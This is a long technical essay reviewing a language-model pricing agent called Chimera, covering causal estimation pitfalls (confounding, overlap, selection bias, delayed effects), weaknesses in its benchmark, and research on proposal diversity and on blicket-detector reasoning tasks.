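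There was a stock-out in 80% of the weeks with a price rise and 20% of the weeks without one. Weeks with a price rise brought in an average of 0.8 × 4,000 - 1,000 = 2,200 dollars more than an ordinary week, and weeks without one brought in an average of 0.2 × 4,000 = 800 dollars more. The naive estimate of a price rise's effect is the difference, a gain of 1,400 dollars, when the true effect is a loss of 1,000.

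Double machine learning gives the same wrong answer. Both of its models use only the recorded state, so the influence of the stock-out stays in both residuals. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general case, in which a new agent has to learn from the logs of an earlier agent that acted on information missing from those logs. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025), the hidden context distorts the observed changes of state as well as the rewards, so Chimera's predictions of trust could be wrong for the same reason as its predictions of profit.

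In the published Chimera the gap is small. GPT-4o reads five quantities about the market, and only sales volume is missing from the starting conditions that Akarlar lists for the estimator. The gap would widen if the agent could also read news, customer reviews or e-mail.

The remedy is to log what the model saw. This works better for a language model than for a human manager, who may act on a conversation that no database contains. A model's choice depends on the text it received and the random sampling of its words. If the log includes the model's version and all of that text, including tool results, it contains every confounder, provided that no person overrides the agent. In the example, recording the stock-outs is enough. Within stock-out weeks, the shop earns 3,000 dollars extra with a rise and 4,000 without, so the rise actually loses 1,000 dollars.

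Using such a log is harder than keeping it. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists as an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for adjustment in systems that assign each query to one of several language models. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that double machine learning can use text and images as control variables. But the models would have to learn from the records which phrases matter, and a shop that makes 52 decisions a year has far too few records for that. A developer would more likely write a program that extracts fields such as "rival out of stock", and it would miss anything the developer had not thought of. The full log may also contain customers' messages, which the shop would have to protect.

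### Too little variation in the records

Even a complete log may not be enough to estimate an action's effect. Double machine learning relies on action residuals, the variation in the agent's actions that the logged variables don't predict. The better those variables predict the actions, the smaller the residuals become. If the agent raised the price in every stock-out week and in no other, no method could separate the effect of the price rise from that of the stock-out.

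Wager and Athey's overlap condition excludes such cases. For an action that the shop either takes (A = 1) or doesn't, there must be some ε above zero such that in every state s

$$\varepsilon < P(A = 1 \mid S = s) < 1 - \varepsilon$$

The rules violate this condition by design. At a price of 60 dollars, Chimera's price floor of 57.50 permits a cut of at most about 4%, so the agent's own records can never include a 20% cut from that price. The estimator will still predict the effect of one by scaling up the effect of smaller changes. This prediction does no harm as long as the checker blocks the cut, but if the owner uses the estimator to decide whether to relax the rule, no relevant data will support the result.

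A language model that nearly always makes the same choice in the same state causes trouble among the permitted actions too. In the simple model above, with n independent records, noise of size σ in the outcome and a standard deviation of σ_V in the action residuals, the standard error of the estimated effect is approximately

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_V \sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose weekly profit varies by 5,000 dollars for reasons unrelated to the price. If the agent's price changes vary by 10 percentage points around what is usual for the state, a year of records gives an estimate of the price's effect on profit with a standard error of about 70 dollars per point. If they vary by only 1 point, the standard error is about 690 dollars, and the shop would need a hundred years of records to reduce it to 70.

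EconML has a setting that requires a minimum amount of variation in each leaf. The setting keeps different states together in larger leaves, which makes the estimates less specific, and it cannot supply variation that the data lack. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a study of countries that adopted the euro, notes that a causal forest "does not create exogenous variation where none exists".

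The shop can create random price variation by experimenting within its rules. After the model has chosen a price, an ordinary program could flip a coin to add or subtract 3%, check the result against the rules again, and log both the coin flip and the final price. The coin flip is a valid instrumental variable, so it also protects the estimate against bias from unlogged context.

Random changes take time or money. With changes of 3% and the same noise in profit, the shop would need about 1,100 weeks, or 21 years, to reach a standard error of 50 dollars per point. Changes of 10% would reduce this to 100 weeks, but customers would notice them. A shop with hundreds of products could randomize each one separately and learn much faster. Existing logs can also help. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), on evaluating language models, uses randomized data to identify the causal quantity and confounded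 logs only to reduce the variance.

### The best of three estimates is usually too high

Even unbiased estimates become biased once the agent picks the highest. Suppose three proposals would each add 1,000 dollars of profit, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars. The agent picks whichever proposal has the luckiest error. The highest of three such errors averages

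$$\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85$$

standard deviations, or about 1,700 dollars. The chosen proposal therefore appears to be worth 2,700 dollars. With ten proposals the excess grows to about 1.5 standard deviations, so a longer list of ideas makes the winning estimate less trustworthy. If the estimates differ in accuracy, the agent also tends to favour actions that the shop has rarely tried, because their errors are larger.

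Leaving the price alone is at a particular disadvantage because Chimera measures every effect relative to no change, so its estimate for "no change" is always zero, without any error. If the other two proposals also have no real effect on profit and their errors are independent, at least one of them will look profitable 75% of the time, and the shop will change its price without any benefit.

The errors in Chimera's estimates are probably not independent, since the same forest evaluates all three proposals. If one proposal cuts the price by 10% and another by 20%, with the same advertising, the estimator multiplies the same θ by 10 and by 20. An error in θ then biases the choice toward the largest permitted change in one direction, which can be worse than choosing at random among equally good proposals.

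Wager and Athey discuss a similar danger in medicine and economics, where researchers may search through subgroups and report only those with extreme effects. Honest trees guard against this when the forest's splits are chosen, but not when the agent later compares proposals. To guard against it there too, the shop could train two forests on separate halves of the records, then use the first to pick a proposal and the second to predict its effect. The choice does not inflate the second forest's prediction, so the agent can keep the old price if that prediction is below zero. The predictions are less accurate, however, because halving the records increases each standard error by about 40%, from 2,000 to 2,800 dollars in the example.

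A program could instead subtract a multiple of the standard error from each estimate before comparing them. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) reviews similar methods, which learn from fixed records and lower the estimated value of actions not found in them. An agent that does this keeps to familiar actions and so avoids many costly mistakes, but its new records contain even less variation.

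### Effects that arrive in later weeks

Suppose each discount brings the shop 3,000 dollars in the same week and costs it 4,000 in the next, because customers have stocked up. An estimator trained on one-week outcomes correctly predicts a gain of 3,000 dollars every week, so the agent offers a discount for ten weeks in a row and expects 30,000 dollars. The shop instead loses 6,000 over those weeks, because the previous week's discount reduces its income in nine of them, and it loses another 4,000 in the eleventh week. Each prediction is correct because it compares a discount with no discount from that week's starting point, but it leaves out how much earlier discounts have already worsened that starting point.

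Chimera accounts for some delayed effects because its estimator predicts the change in trust, and the value placed on trust represents later profit. It would miss a drop in demand after customers stock up, because the state doesn't record how much they have at home. One-week predictions can also undervalue an action with lasting effects. A new price stays in force until the agent changes it, so a price increase that adds 2,840 dollars a week is worth more than an advertising campaign that adds 2,840 dollars once.

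Akarlar describes the predictions as covering a "multi-week horizon" without stating how many weeks of profit the outcome includes. Measuring profit over a longer period would cause a different problem, because profit over five weeks also depends on the four decisions that follow the first. If the agent usually reversed its price rises a week later, the estimator would learn the effect of a rise followed by a cut, which would be a poor guide for a shop that means to keep the higher price.

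Adjusting for the later states does not fix this. The first week's price affects trust in the second week, which in turn affects the second week's price. Holding trust constant removes the part of the first price's effect that works through trust, but ignoring it lets trust confound the effect of the second price. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* calls this dynamic confounding and notes that it makes effects harder to identify and estimate.

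Sequential methods deal with the decisions together. EconML has a separate class for this, DynamicDML, which estimates the effect of the last decision first, subtracts it from the outcome, and works backward to the earlier ones.

It needs data on many sequences of decisions. With three options a week, there are 81 possible four-week plans, but a year has only 13 separate four-week periods, so a single shop could try at most 13 plans in that time. To estimate the effects of the rest, the shop would have to assume that the effects follow a simple pattern. Chimera's 25,000 simulated episodes could probably supply enough sequences, but the estimates would include any errors in how the simulator models customers.

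### Retraining on the agent's own decisions

Chimera retrains its estimator every ten weeks on the data accumulated so far. Akarlar does this because the market may change, for example if a new competitor makes customers more sensitive to price. But ten weeks add only ten decisions. If the program simply adds them to the original 25,000 episodes, the new records make up about 0.2% of the data after fifty weeks, and the forest will hardly change. Akarlar does not report whether the program gives recent records more weight. If it does, the estimator adapts faster and depends more on the agent's own choices.

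Those choices can correct overestimates but leave underestimates in place. If the estimator overrates an action, the agent takes it and gets worse results than predicted, so the next retraining lowers the estimate. But if two unlucky weeks have made a profitable price rise look harmful, the agent avoids it. The next retraining then has only the same two weeks of evidence about that price rise, so the error can last indefinitely.

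Retraining also affects the bias from unlogged context. In the stock-out example, the estimator reports a gain of 1,400 dollars from a price rise, which leads the agent to raise prices more often. If the agent raises prices in 95% of stock-out weeks and still in 20% of other weeks, the estimated gain from the new records grows to about 2,070 dollars. If it raises them in 80% of stock-out weeks and 60% of other weeks, price rises are less closely linked to stock-outs, and the new estimate is a loss of about 50 dollars. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that an agent's interaction with its environment amplifies such bias. The calculation suggests that whether the bias grows depends on the weeks in which the agent changes its behaviour.

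The confidence intervals become less reliable too. Wager and Athey's theory assumes independent records, but each week in a single shop starts with the price and trust carried over from the previous week. Fifty such weeks may contain much less information than fifty independent ones, which would make the intervals too narrow.

A shop can guard against these errors by continuing to randomize some prices and using the data from those weeks to test a new estimator before it replaces the old one. This test is slow for the same reason that small random price changes take years to reveal an effect. In the meantime, a program can withhold the estimator's prediction if there are too few comparable records, or if the interval includes both a large gain and a large loss, and then keep the current price or ask the owner. When neither an instrument nor a substitute for the hidden confounder is available,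 *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes a related method that measures how much predictions vary across all the world models (models of how the environment responds to actions) that fit the data. The agent can then be more cautious when the predictions vary widely.

Akarlar similarly intends the agent to act conservatively or gather more information when confidence scores are low, but GPT-4o has to judge what counts as low. He leaves it to future work to make the agent recognize when its causal model is unreliable and refer the decision to a person.

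When the agent abstains, the shop loses any profit the skipped actions would have made. The estimator also gets no data on those actions, so an agent that always abstains in unfamiliar states will never learn what works there. To find out, the shop has to try some prices whose effects it cannot yet predict, and during those trials only the rules limit how bad a price can be.

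## Chimera's benchmark and what it can show

Akarlar tested Chimera in EcommerceSimulatorV5, a simulator of his own design with no rival in its demand formula. In week t the shop sells

$$Q_t = 800 \times f_{\text{price}} \times f_{\text{trust}} \times f_{\text{ad}} \times f_{\text{season}}$$

units. The price factor follows the elasticity of 1.2. The advertising factor grows with the logarithm of spending, so each extra dollar brings in fewer additional sales. The season factor moves demand up and down by 20% over the year. Trust matters a great deal, since demand triples when it rises from 0.4 to 0.8. With a price of p, a unit cost of 50 dollars, a weekly overhead of 3,000 dollars and advertising spending of a, the week's profit is

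$$\pi_t = (p_t - 50)\,Q_t - 3{,}000 - a_t$$

Akarlar gives two incompatible accounts of how trust changes. In his list of parameters, trust rises by 3% in a week with a price cut of more than 5%, falls by 2% in a week with a price rise of more than 10%, gains a little from advertising and decays slightly every week. In his equation, trust rises by 0.006 in every week without a price rise. By that equation, a shop that never changed its price would go from 0.7 to full trust in 50 weeks, and Chimera's best final trust in the main comparison, 0.78, would be a poor result. The parameter list fits the results better. Akarlar reports that one agent kept cutting its price and reached full trust by week 12, and twelve weekly gains of 3% would raise trust from 0.7 to almost exactly 1. Anyone rebuilding the simulator from the paper alone would still have to guess which account it follows.

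### The nine runs

The benchmark compares three agents, all of which use GPT-4o with the same settings. The model-only agent carries out whatever GPT-4o decides. The agent with rules adds the rule checker, which sends the model a report of any repair. Chimera runs the full loop.

Each agent ran the shop for one year under each of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to maximize long-term profit while maintaining brand trust. The volume-focused instruction was to seek profit through "aggressive volume expansion", and the margin-focused one was to seek it through premium prices. Brand trust started at 0.7 in every run.

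| Instruction | Agent | Profit | Final trust | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Model only | $1.34M | 0.65 | 8.7% |
| Neutral | Model with rules | $1.69M | 0.68 | 0% |
| Neutral | Chimera | $1.89M | 0.77 | 0% |
| Volume | Model only | -$99K | 0.74 | 82.7% |
| Volume | Model with rules | $658K | 0.72 | 0% |
| Volume | Chimera | $1.52M | 0.71 | 0% |
| Margin | Model only | $1.62M | 0.47 | 11.5% |
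| Margin | Model with rules | $1.69M | 0.63 | 0% |
| Margin | Chimera | $1.96M | 0.78 | 0% |

When instructed to focus on volume, the model-only agent cut its price to around the unit cost and proposed prices below cost 43 times in 52 weeks. It lost $99,000, which is less than the $156,000 in overhead that a shop would have lost by selling nothing all year.

The rule checker turned this loss into a profit of $658,000. Both agents had the same instruction, so the $757,000 difference is the benchmark's best evidence for any of the components. The comparison uses only one run of each agent, but the mechanism is simple. The model kept proposing deep discounts, and the checker kept the price at the floor, where each sale still earned a few dollars.

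That agent's profit therefore depended heavily on the price floor. If demand follows the elasticity of 1.2 at every price, gross profit at 100 dollars is almost three times as high as at 59. An owner who set the floor at 100 dollars might have matched Chimera's profit without any estimator.

Chimera did not discount deeply when instructed to focus on volume. Akarlar attributes this to the estimator, whose predictions showed the model that heavy discounting would raise sales but lose money.

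### Figures that disagree

In the margin-focused run, the model-only agent's loss of trust is 32.8% in the results table and 48.6% in Akarlar's abstract. These correspond to final trust scores of 0.47 and 0.36. The lower score is impossible in the simulator as he describes it, because trust cannot fall below 0.4. In the same agent's volume-focused run, final trust is 0.74 in the table and 1.000 in the text.

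In Akarlar's table, Chimera had the lowest trust of the three in the volume-focused runs, although he also states that it had the highest in every condition.

Some of the headline percentages don't follow from the table either. He claims up to 42% more profit than the best alternative and 130 to 198% more than the model alone. In the table, Chimera beat the best alternative by 12% in the neutral run, 16% in the margin-focused run and 131% in the volume-focused run. It beat the model alone by 41% in the neutral run and 21% in the margin-focused run. The model alone lost money in the volume-focused run, so a percentage lead there isn't meaningful. The 42% may be left over from an earlier benchmark, since a month before the paper aytuakarlar had announced a 43% lead over the nearest rival, with full trust and a profit of 2 million dollars.

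Akarlar also misstates the amount of evidence, multiplying 3 agents by 2 biased instructions by 52 weeks and getting 156 weeks. The correct product is 312, and the neutral runs bring the total to 468. These errors suggest that the figures come from more than one set of runs, which makes the exact values hard to rely on, but they don't show that Chimera performed worse than the table indicates.

### Architecture or prompt

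The prompt made a very large difference to profit in Akarlar's results, although he concludes that an agent's reliability depends on its architecture and not on prompt engineering. Replacing the volume-focused instruction with the neutral one raised profit by $1.44 million for the model-only agent and by $1.03 million for the agent with rules. Under the neutral instruction, adding the rules raised profit by $0.35 million, and adding the estimator and Chimera's four-phase procedure raised it by another $0.20 million.

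His argument rests on the consistency of Chimera's profit, which varied by only 0.44 million dollars across the three instructions, compared with 1.03 million for the agent with rules and 1.72 million for the model alone. This would be strong evidence if all three agents had received the same biased prompts, but the paper gives three different accounts of what Chimera received. According to the description of the architecture, Chimera receives the balanced objective of profit and trust, with the volume or margin focus added as "organizational context". According to the results, it receives the same biased prompt as the other agents. According to the conclusion, it receives the same neutral instructions in every scenario.

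The description of the architecture is the most detailed of the three and includes the prompt's text. If it is right, Chimera had an explicit instruction, which the other agents lacked, to balance profit and trust. This instruction might account for much of its resistance to the bias. Akarlar could easily test this by adding the instruction to the other agents' prompts. He argues that no amount of prompt tuning would make the model-only agent competitive, but he reports no attempt to tune its prompt.

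The neutral runs are the cleaner comparison because all three agents had the same goal. In those runs, Chimera led the agent with rules by about 12%. Even this difference cannot be attributed to the estimator alone, because Chimera's prompt also requires it to list three alternatives and compare them. An agent with rules but no estimator could do the same, and writing down three options before choosing may help by itself.

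### One run per agent

Akarlar acknowledges using a single random seed for the simulator and leaves repeated runs to future work. He says the fixed seed gives every agent the same conditions. The seed does not control the randomness in GPT-4o's output, so a second run with the same seed could produce different results.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this kind of variation in 60,000 agent runs. The success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation persisted at a temperature of zero. Differences can grow in long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work with business software, found the most variation in complex tasks that involve several applications, where an early difference affects everything that follows. The same can happen in a simulated year in a shop, because an early price rise changes trust and therefore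 demand for months. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which agents run a simulated vending machine, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model of the time, failed completely in some runs.

The weekly figures can give a false sense of certainty. In the neutral runs, Chimera earned 36,308 dollars a week on average, with a standard deviation of 5,875. The agent with rules earned 32,479, with a standard deviation of 7,184. If the weeks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

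$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}875^2 + 7{,}184^2}{52}} \approx 1{,}290 \text{ dollars}$$

and the difference of 3,829 dollars would be about three times as large, too much to put down to chance. But price and trust carry over from week to week, so the weeks are not independent. What matters is how much the yearly total would change if the same agent ran the year again, and a single run contains no information about that.

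The five runs with different trust multipliers give a rough idea, because they all used the neutral instruction.

| Value of a point of trust | Profit | Final trust | Settings that did better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,215,620 | 0.835 | none |
| $100,000 | $2,107,171 | 0.815 | $50,000 |
| $150,000 | $1,968,292 | 0.769 | all four others |
| $200,000 | $2,050,229 | 0.819 | $50,000 and $300,000 |
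| $300,000 | $2,083,349 | 0.846 | none |

Profit varies by $247,000 across the five runs in this table, more than the $199,000 difference between Chimera and the agent with rules in the neutral comparison. All five runs also earned more than Chimera's main neutral run, which made $1.89 million. Akarlar doesn't state which valuation he used for that run. If it was one of the five in the table, two runs of the same set-up differed by at least $80,000.

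The same runs also offer some support for Chimera. Including the main run, there are six Chimera runs under the neutral instruction, and all six earned more than the single run of the agent with rules. If the two agents were equally good, that single run would still come last of the seven one time in seven. Chimera's lead is probably real in this simulator, but the evidence is weak, and a few more runs could settle the question.

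*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows earlier advice to run each task several times and to calculate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. For Chimera, treating the five valuations as repeats of one experiment gives a standard deviation of about 90,000 dollars between runs. If the agent with rules varies by the same amount, five runs of each agent would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 57,000 dollars, so a gap of 199,000 dollars would be hard to explain by chance.

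The table also casts doubt on the multiplier as a way to control the agent. The 50,000-dollar setting did better on both profit and trust than three of the other four, including the 150,000-dollar setting. Only the 300,000-dollar setting ended with more trust, by 0.011 points, and it earned 132,000 dollars less. Even at 300,000 dollars a point, the extra trust is worth only 3,300 dollars, so an owner with any of the five valuations would have preferred the result of the 50,000-dollar run.

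### The estimator's head start

Akarlar does not name the simulator that produced the estimator's 25,000 training episodes. It was probably the one he used for the benchmark, because the paper describes no other. He also warns that the predictions may get worse if the agent's environment differs from the one in the training data, which suggests that the two were the same in the test.

If each episode is one weekly decision, the estimator was trained on the equivalent of 480 years of this shop's records before Chimera set its first price, more than a real shop would have. The other two agents started with no such records. Chimera's lead may therefore come from having data on how these simulated customers behave, regardless of the method used to analyze it. If a program chose the training actions at random, which a real shop would not do, an ordinary regression might have predicted the effects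 about as well as the causal forest. Akarlar could test whether the data explains the lead by substituting such a regression, or by giving the other agents a summary of the same records.

### How hard the shop is to run

It is also unclear how much skill this shop requires. With a constant elasticity of 1.2 and a unit cost of 50 dollars, and leaving trust aside, the most profitable price is

$$50 \times \frac{1.2}{1.2 - 1} = 300 \text{ dollars}$$

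which is twice the price cap. Below the cap, a higher price is always better for gross profit. In the neutral run, Chimera kept its price between 105 and 125 dollars. A price of 150 would have brought in about 12% more gross profit than the middle of that range, provided that trust and advertising stayed the same.

It is uncertain whether trust would have stayed the same, because two of Akarlar's runs had conflicting results. When a point of trust was valued at 50,000 dollars, Chimera held its price between 145 and 150 dollars, made the highest profit of any run and ended with a trust of 0.835. The model-only agent in the margin-focused run also raised its price to 150 dollars early and kept it there, but it lost much of its trust and earned 1.62 million. Advertising or the size of the individual price rises may explain the difference. The successful run contradicts Akarlar's explanation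 that above 125 dollars the loss of trust outweighs the gain in margin.

A simple program would help test whether the benchmark can show the value of a causal model. According to the parameter list, price rises of less than 10% do not reduce trust, so the program could raise the price from $100 to $150 over five weeks, set a steady advertising budget and change nothing for the rest of the year. If it earned about $2 million, the benchmark would be too easy to show that value.

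Studies of pricing agents do include such controls. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares language models against fixed prices, simple rules such as undercutting the last price, and learning algorithms tuned for the task. It also screens each candidate set-up over five random seeds.

### Comparisons that are missing

Akarlar never ran the model with the estimator but without the rules, so his results cannot separate the estimator's contribution from that of the rules. Under the neutral instruction, adding the rules to the model alone raised profit by 0.35 million dollars. An agent with the estimator but no rules might have earned 1.89 million, in which case the rules would add nothing to profit when the estimator is present. Or it might have earned only 1.4 million, if GPT-4o needs the rules to stay within the range where the estimator's predictions are accurate.

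Akarlar also did not run the estimator without the language model. An action in this shop consists of two numbers, a price and an advertising budget. When the current price is 110 dollars and last week's advertising was 1,000 dollars, the rules permit 85 whole-dollar prices and 21 advertising budgets in steps of 100 dollars, or 1,785 combinations. At 50 milliseconds per prediction, the figure Akarlar gives, an ordinary program could evaluate all of them in about 90 seconds and pick the best. If that program matched Chimera's profit, GPT-4o would be unnecessary in this shop, and evidence for the value of language-model proposals would have to come from shops with more complicated decisions.

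All the runs used GPT-4o. Akarlar doubts that larger models will make the other components unnecessary, but says that the model is easy to replace and that somebody should test this. Small version changes can matter. When *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tried out models for a pricing experiment, DeepSeek-V3 failed a preliminary test with a single seller, while DeepSeek-V3.1 produced usable behaviour.

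A newer model would not necessarily price well on its own. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, in a simulated market with hidden customer preferences and rivals that adapt. Even the most successful model earned less than a third of the profit possible in hindsight. That market is harder than Akarlar's shop, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but the same measure would be useful there. Without an estimate of the highest possible profit, nobody can tell whether Chimera's 1.89 million dollars is close to it or far below it.

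### Replication and later tests

Akarlar published his code and a demonstration, but no one seems to have independently replicated the benchmark. He mentions promising early results from a version that manages financial portfolios and from Colosseum, a framework in which several agents compete, but the paper gives no figures for either. No results from the portfolio version seem to have appeared since. In February 2026, the paper's public record still listed only the original October 2025 version.

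Other researchers have built simulated businesses that could give Chimera a test its author did not design. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, including Merchant-Bench and StoreBench, which each simulate one online store, and E-Commerce Bench, which simulates up to four stores with a shared warehouse. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket in which the agent also has to reorder goods, choose suppliers and avoid running out of cash. Only a few of the seven models tested in it kept the supermarket going for the full 180 days, and the best did far worse than a policy with privileged information about the simulation.

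## When the right proposal is missing

The agent can choose only among the actions that the language model proposes, unless a program can list every option, as it could in Akarlar's shop. Suppose the candle shop would do best to sell its candles bundled with matches, but the model proposes only three different prices. Even if the rule checker approves all three and the estimator ranks them correctly, the agent cannot choose the bundle.

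### How many proposals are enough

If each proposal is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, then k proposals all fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The probability that at least one is acceptable is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If p = 0.2, the probability that at least one proposal is acceptable is 1 - 0.8³, or 49%, with three proposals and 1 - 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, with ten. An agent that requests three, as Chimera does, would have no acceptable proposal in about half of all weeks.

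Extra proposals help less when they are similar. If the model gives the same answer every time, ten proposals are no better than one. In a milder case, p averages 0.2 across weeks. In half of the weeks each proposal is acceptable with probability 0.4, and in the other half the model never proposes an acceptable option. Three proposals then include an acceptable one in 39% of weeks and ten in just under 50%, and adding more cannot raise the rate above 50%.

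Sampling proposals without repetition is more likely to produce an acceptable one than sampling them independently. If the model has five equally likely proposals and one is acceptable, three different proposals include it 60% of the time, compared with 49% for three that may repeat.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures variety as the chance that two answers drawn in the same state lead to different actions. If eight of ten answers keep the price and two raise it by 5%, that chance is 32/90, or 36%. Comparing actions rather than wording matters because different text can have the same effect. *Agent Alpha* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, gives the example of two clicks on the same download button, two pixels apart. Its search program rejects the second as a duplicate.

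### Raising the variety

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tried this in TextWorld, a set of text adventures in which the agent types commands to find and prepare ingredients. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 39% of the available points at a temperature of 0, 14% at 1, and nothing at 1.5, because more and more of its commands were invalid. Raising the temperature worked better in a game where the agent chose among five buttons 500 times per run, and one button gave a reward more often than the rest. At a temperature of 0, the model never pressed the best button in the second half of 18 out of 20 runs, while at 1.5 it pressed that button at least once in the second half of every run.

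In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why longer answers suffer. They examined the probabilities that 14 models assign to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A few valid tokens take most of the probability, and the long tail mixes valid and invalid ones. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, so the model picks invalid tokens as well as the rare valid ones, and the errors compound with each token. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first.

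Asking for originality has a modest effect. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using one plain prompt and five that asked for something creative or unexpected. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that rise could be due to chance.

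Their data also suggest that asking for a list helps. About 80% of the answers about time compared it to a river. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors, though these answers came mostly from five of the models.

Gurjar and colleagues built their method on such lists. When the agent decides to explore, it requests 20 actions from the model in one answer. A program discards those the agent has already tried in that situation and picks among the rest, favouring those the model assigns a high probability. In TextWorld this beat the best temperature setting for all three models tested, by 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 for Mistral Small 22B and 17 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The Llama agent also repeated actions in the same situation less often, with 185 repeats compared with more than 600 for each of the other prompting methods.

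When the researchers picked at random from the same lists, the agent did worse than one with an ordinary prompt. A longer list therefore needs a good ranking method. In the three-part design, the estimator ranks the proposals, but the highest of many estimates is usually an overestimate.

The simplest way to use rejected proposals as feedback is to discard what the agent has already tried. A rule checker can also return more information, such as which rule a proposal broke, as the critics in LLM-Modulo do. This makes the next proposal more likely to be permitted, but not necessarily much different from the last one. For example, a model told that 55 dollars is too low may propose 58.

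A program can also add its own options. *SCOUT* (2026) plans how to move objects that hide a target. A language model suggests which objects to move and in which direction, and a program adds a few fallback moves calculated from the scene, such as pulling the blocking object forward, in case the model missed a useful one.

Some options are so rare that none of this is practical. An option that turns up once in a thousand draws needs 693 draws for an even chance of appearing. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found some original ones, so the models could write such poems but seldom did.

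### The blicket task

More draws don't help if the model's assumptions exclude the right option. To study this in children, psychologists use a box that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The child has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule the box follows. Any one blicket is enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires all the blickets to be on the box together.

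Suppose the box stays dark with object A alone and with object B alone. A child who considers only disjunctive rules will conclude that neither is a blicket and may never try them together, which could show that the box needs both. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children who had first learned about both kinds of rule tried an average of 5.4 different combinations, compared with 3.8 for the others.

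Adults tend to assume a disjunctive rule, while preschool children readily accept a conjunctive one if the evidence supports it. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, 2025) found the adult bias in language-model agents too. According to *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults struggle with conjunctive rules partly because they watch demonstrations instead of experimenting, but language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests.

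### A detector that changes its rule

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* by changing the rule partway through. Their simulated detector has five objects, A to E. The agent places or removes one object at a time, sees whether the detector is active, and has up to 75 actions before it must name the blickets and say which of the two types of rule described in the prompt applies. Five objects allow 57 rules (31 sets of blickets times two types, minus 5 because the types coincide for a single blicket). All the agents found the rule every time when it stayed fixed.

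In the main experiment, the detector at first needs A and B together. After a set number of activations, it switches to another rule without notice. Under all 57 rules, the detector never changes, so an agent that considers only those rules cannot correctly explain what it sees. Alderete and colleagues call adding such a missing possibility "hypothesis-space restructuring."

They compared three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason and act:

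- The base agent received only the task description.
- The second agent also had a context graph, a set of four stages with instructions: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the answer. A program kept track of the stage and allowed only certain moves between stages.
- The third agent had the graph and four monitors, which the paper calls dynamic behaviors. After at least ten steps, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the record suggested that a reliable rule had stopped working. At a score of 6 or more, the program added a fifth stage for investigating rule changes and told the agent: "The causal rule appears to have changed." The other monitors looked for a lack of progress, an effect of placement order, and random activation.

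In the hardest version, the new rule required C, D and E together. Each agent played 50 episodes.

| | Base | Graph | Graph and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the switch (always right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered after the switch, with no activation under the new rule (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Activated the detector under the new rule, right answer | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Activated the detector under the new rule, wrong answer | 8 | 2 | 2 |
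| Total right | 35 | 34 | 45 |

The graph alone did not raise the total. It made the agent experiment for longer, so the agent triggered the switch more often, and in 14 episodes it then submitted the old answer. But when the agent had activated the detector under the new rule, it answered correctly in 31 of 33 episodes (94%), compared with 73% for the base agent. Adding the monitors cut the outdated answers from 14 to 3.

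The base agent activated the detector but answered wrongly eight times, and each time it named all five objects. It had evidently found that the detector lights up with everything on it, but had not worked out which objects were unnecessary. Finding this out takes seven actions. The agent must remove A and B, which changes nothing, then remove C, D and E in turn, putting C and D back when the detector goes dark. The correct rule was among the 57 the agent knew about, so the graph helped mainly by making the search among known hypotheses more orderly, not by adding a new one.

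The benefit of the full system also depends on the version of the task. When the new rule was easier and took effect after three activations, the full system was right in 98 of 110 episodes and the base agent in 96. When the rule changed after five activations, the base agent was right in all 50 episodes, the agent with the graph in 45, and the full system in 42. The base agent usually stopped before the rule changed, and the scoring rewarded it for stopping early.

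### Are the pathways separable?

Alderete and colleagues call the two components separable because each seems to affect a different measure. The graph improves what they call reasoning quality, the share of correct answers among episodes in which the agent has activated the detector under the new rule. The monitors improve what they call reasoning eligibility by bringing more episodes to that point. The researchers attribute 94% of the gain in reasoning quality to the graph.

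There is good evidence that the monitors affected outdated answers. The two agents with the graph differed only in the monitors, and a difference of 14 to 3 would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). The evidence that the effects are separate is weaker.

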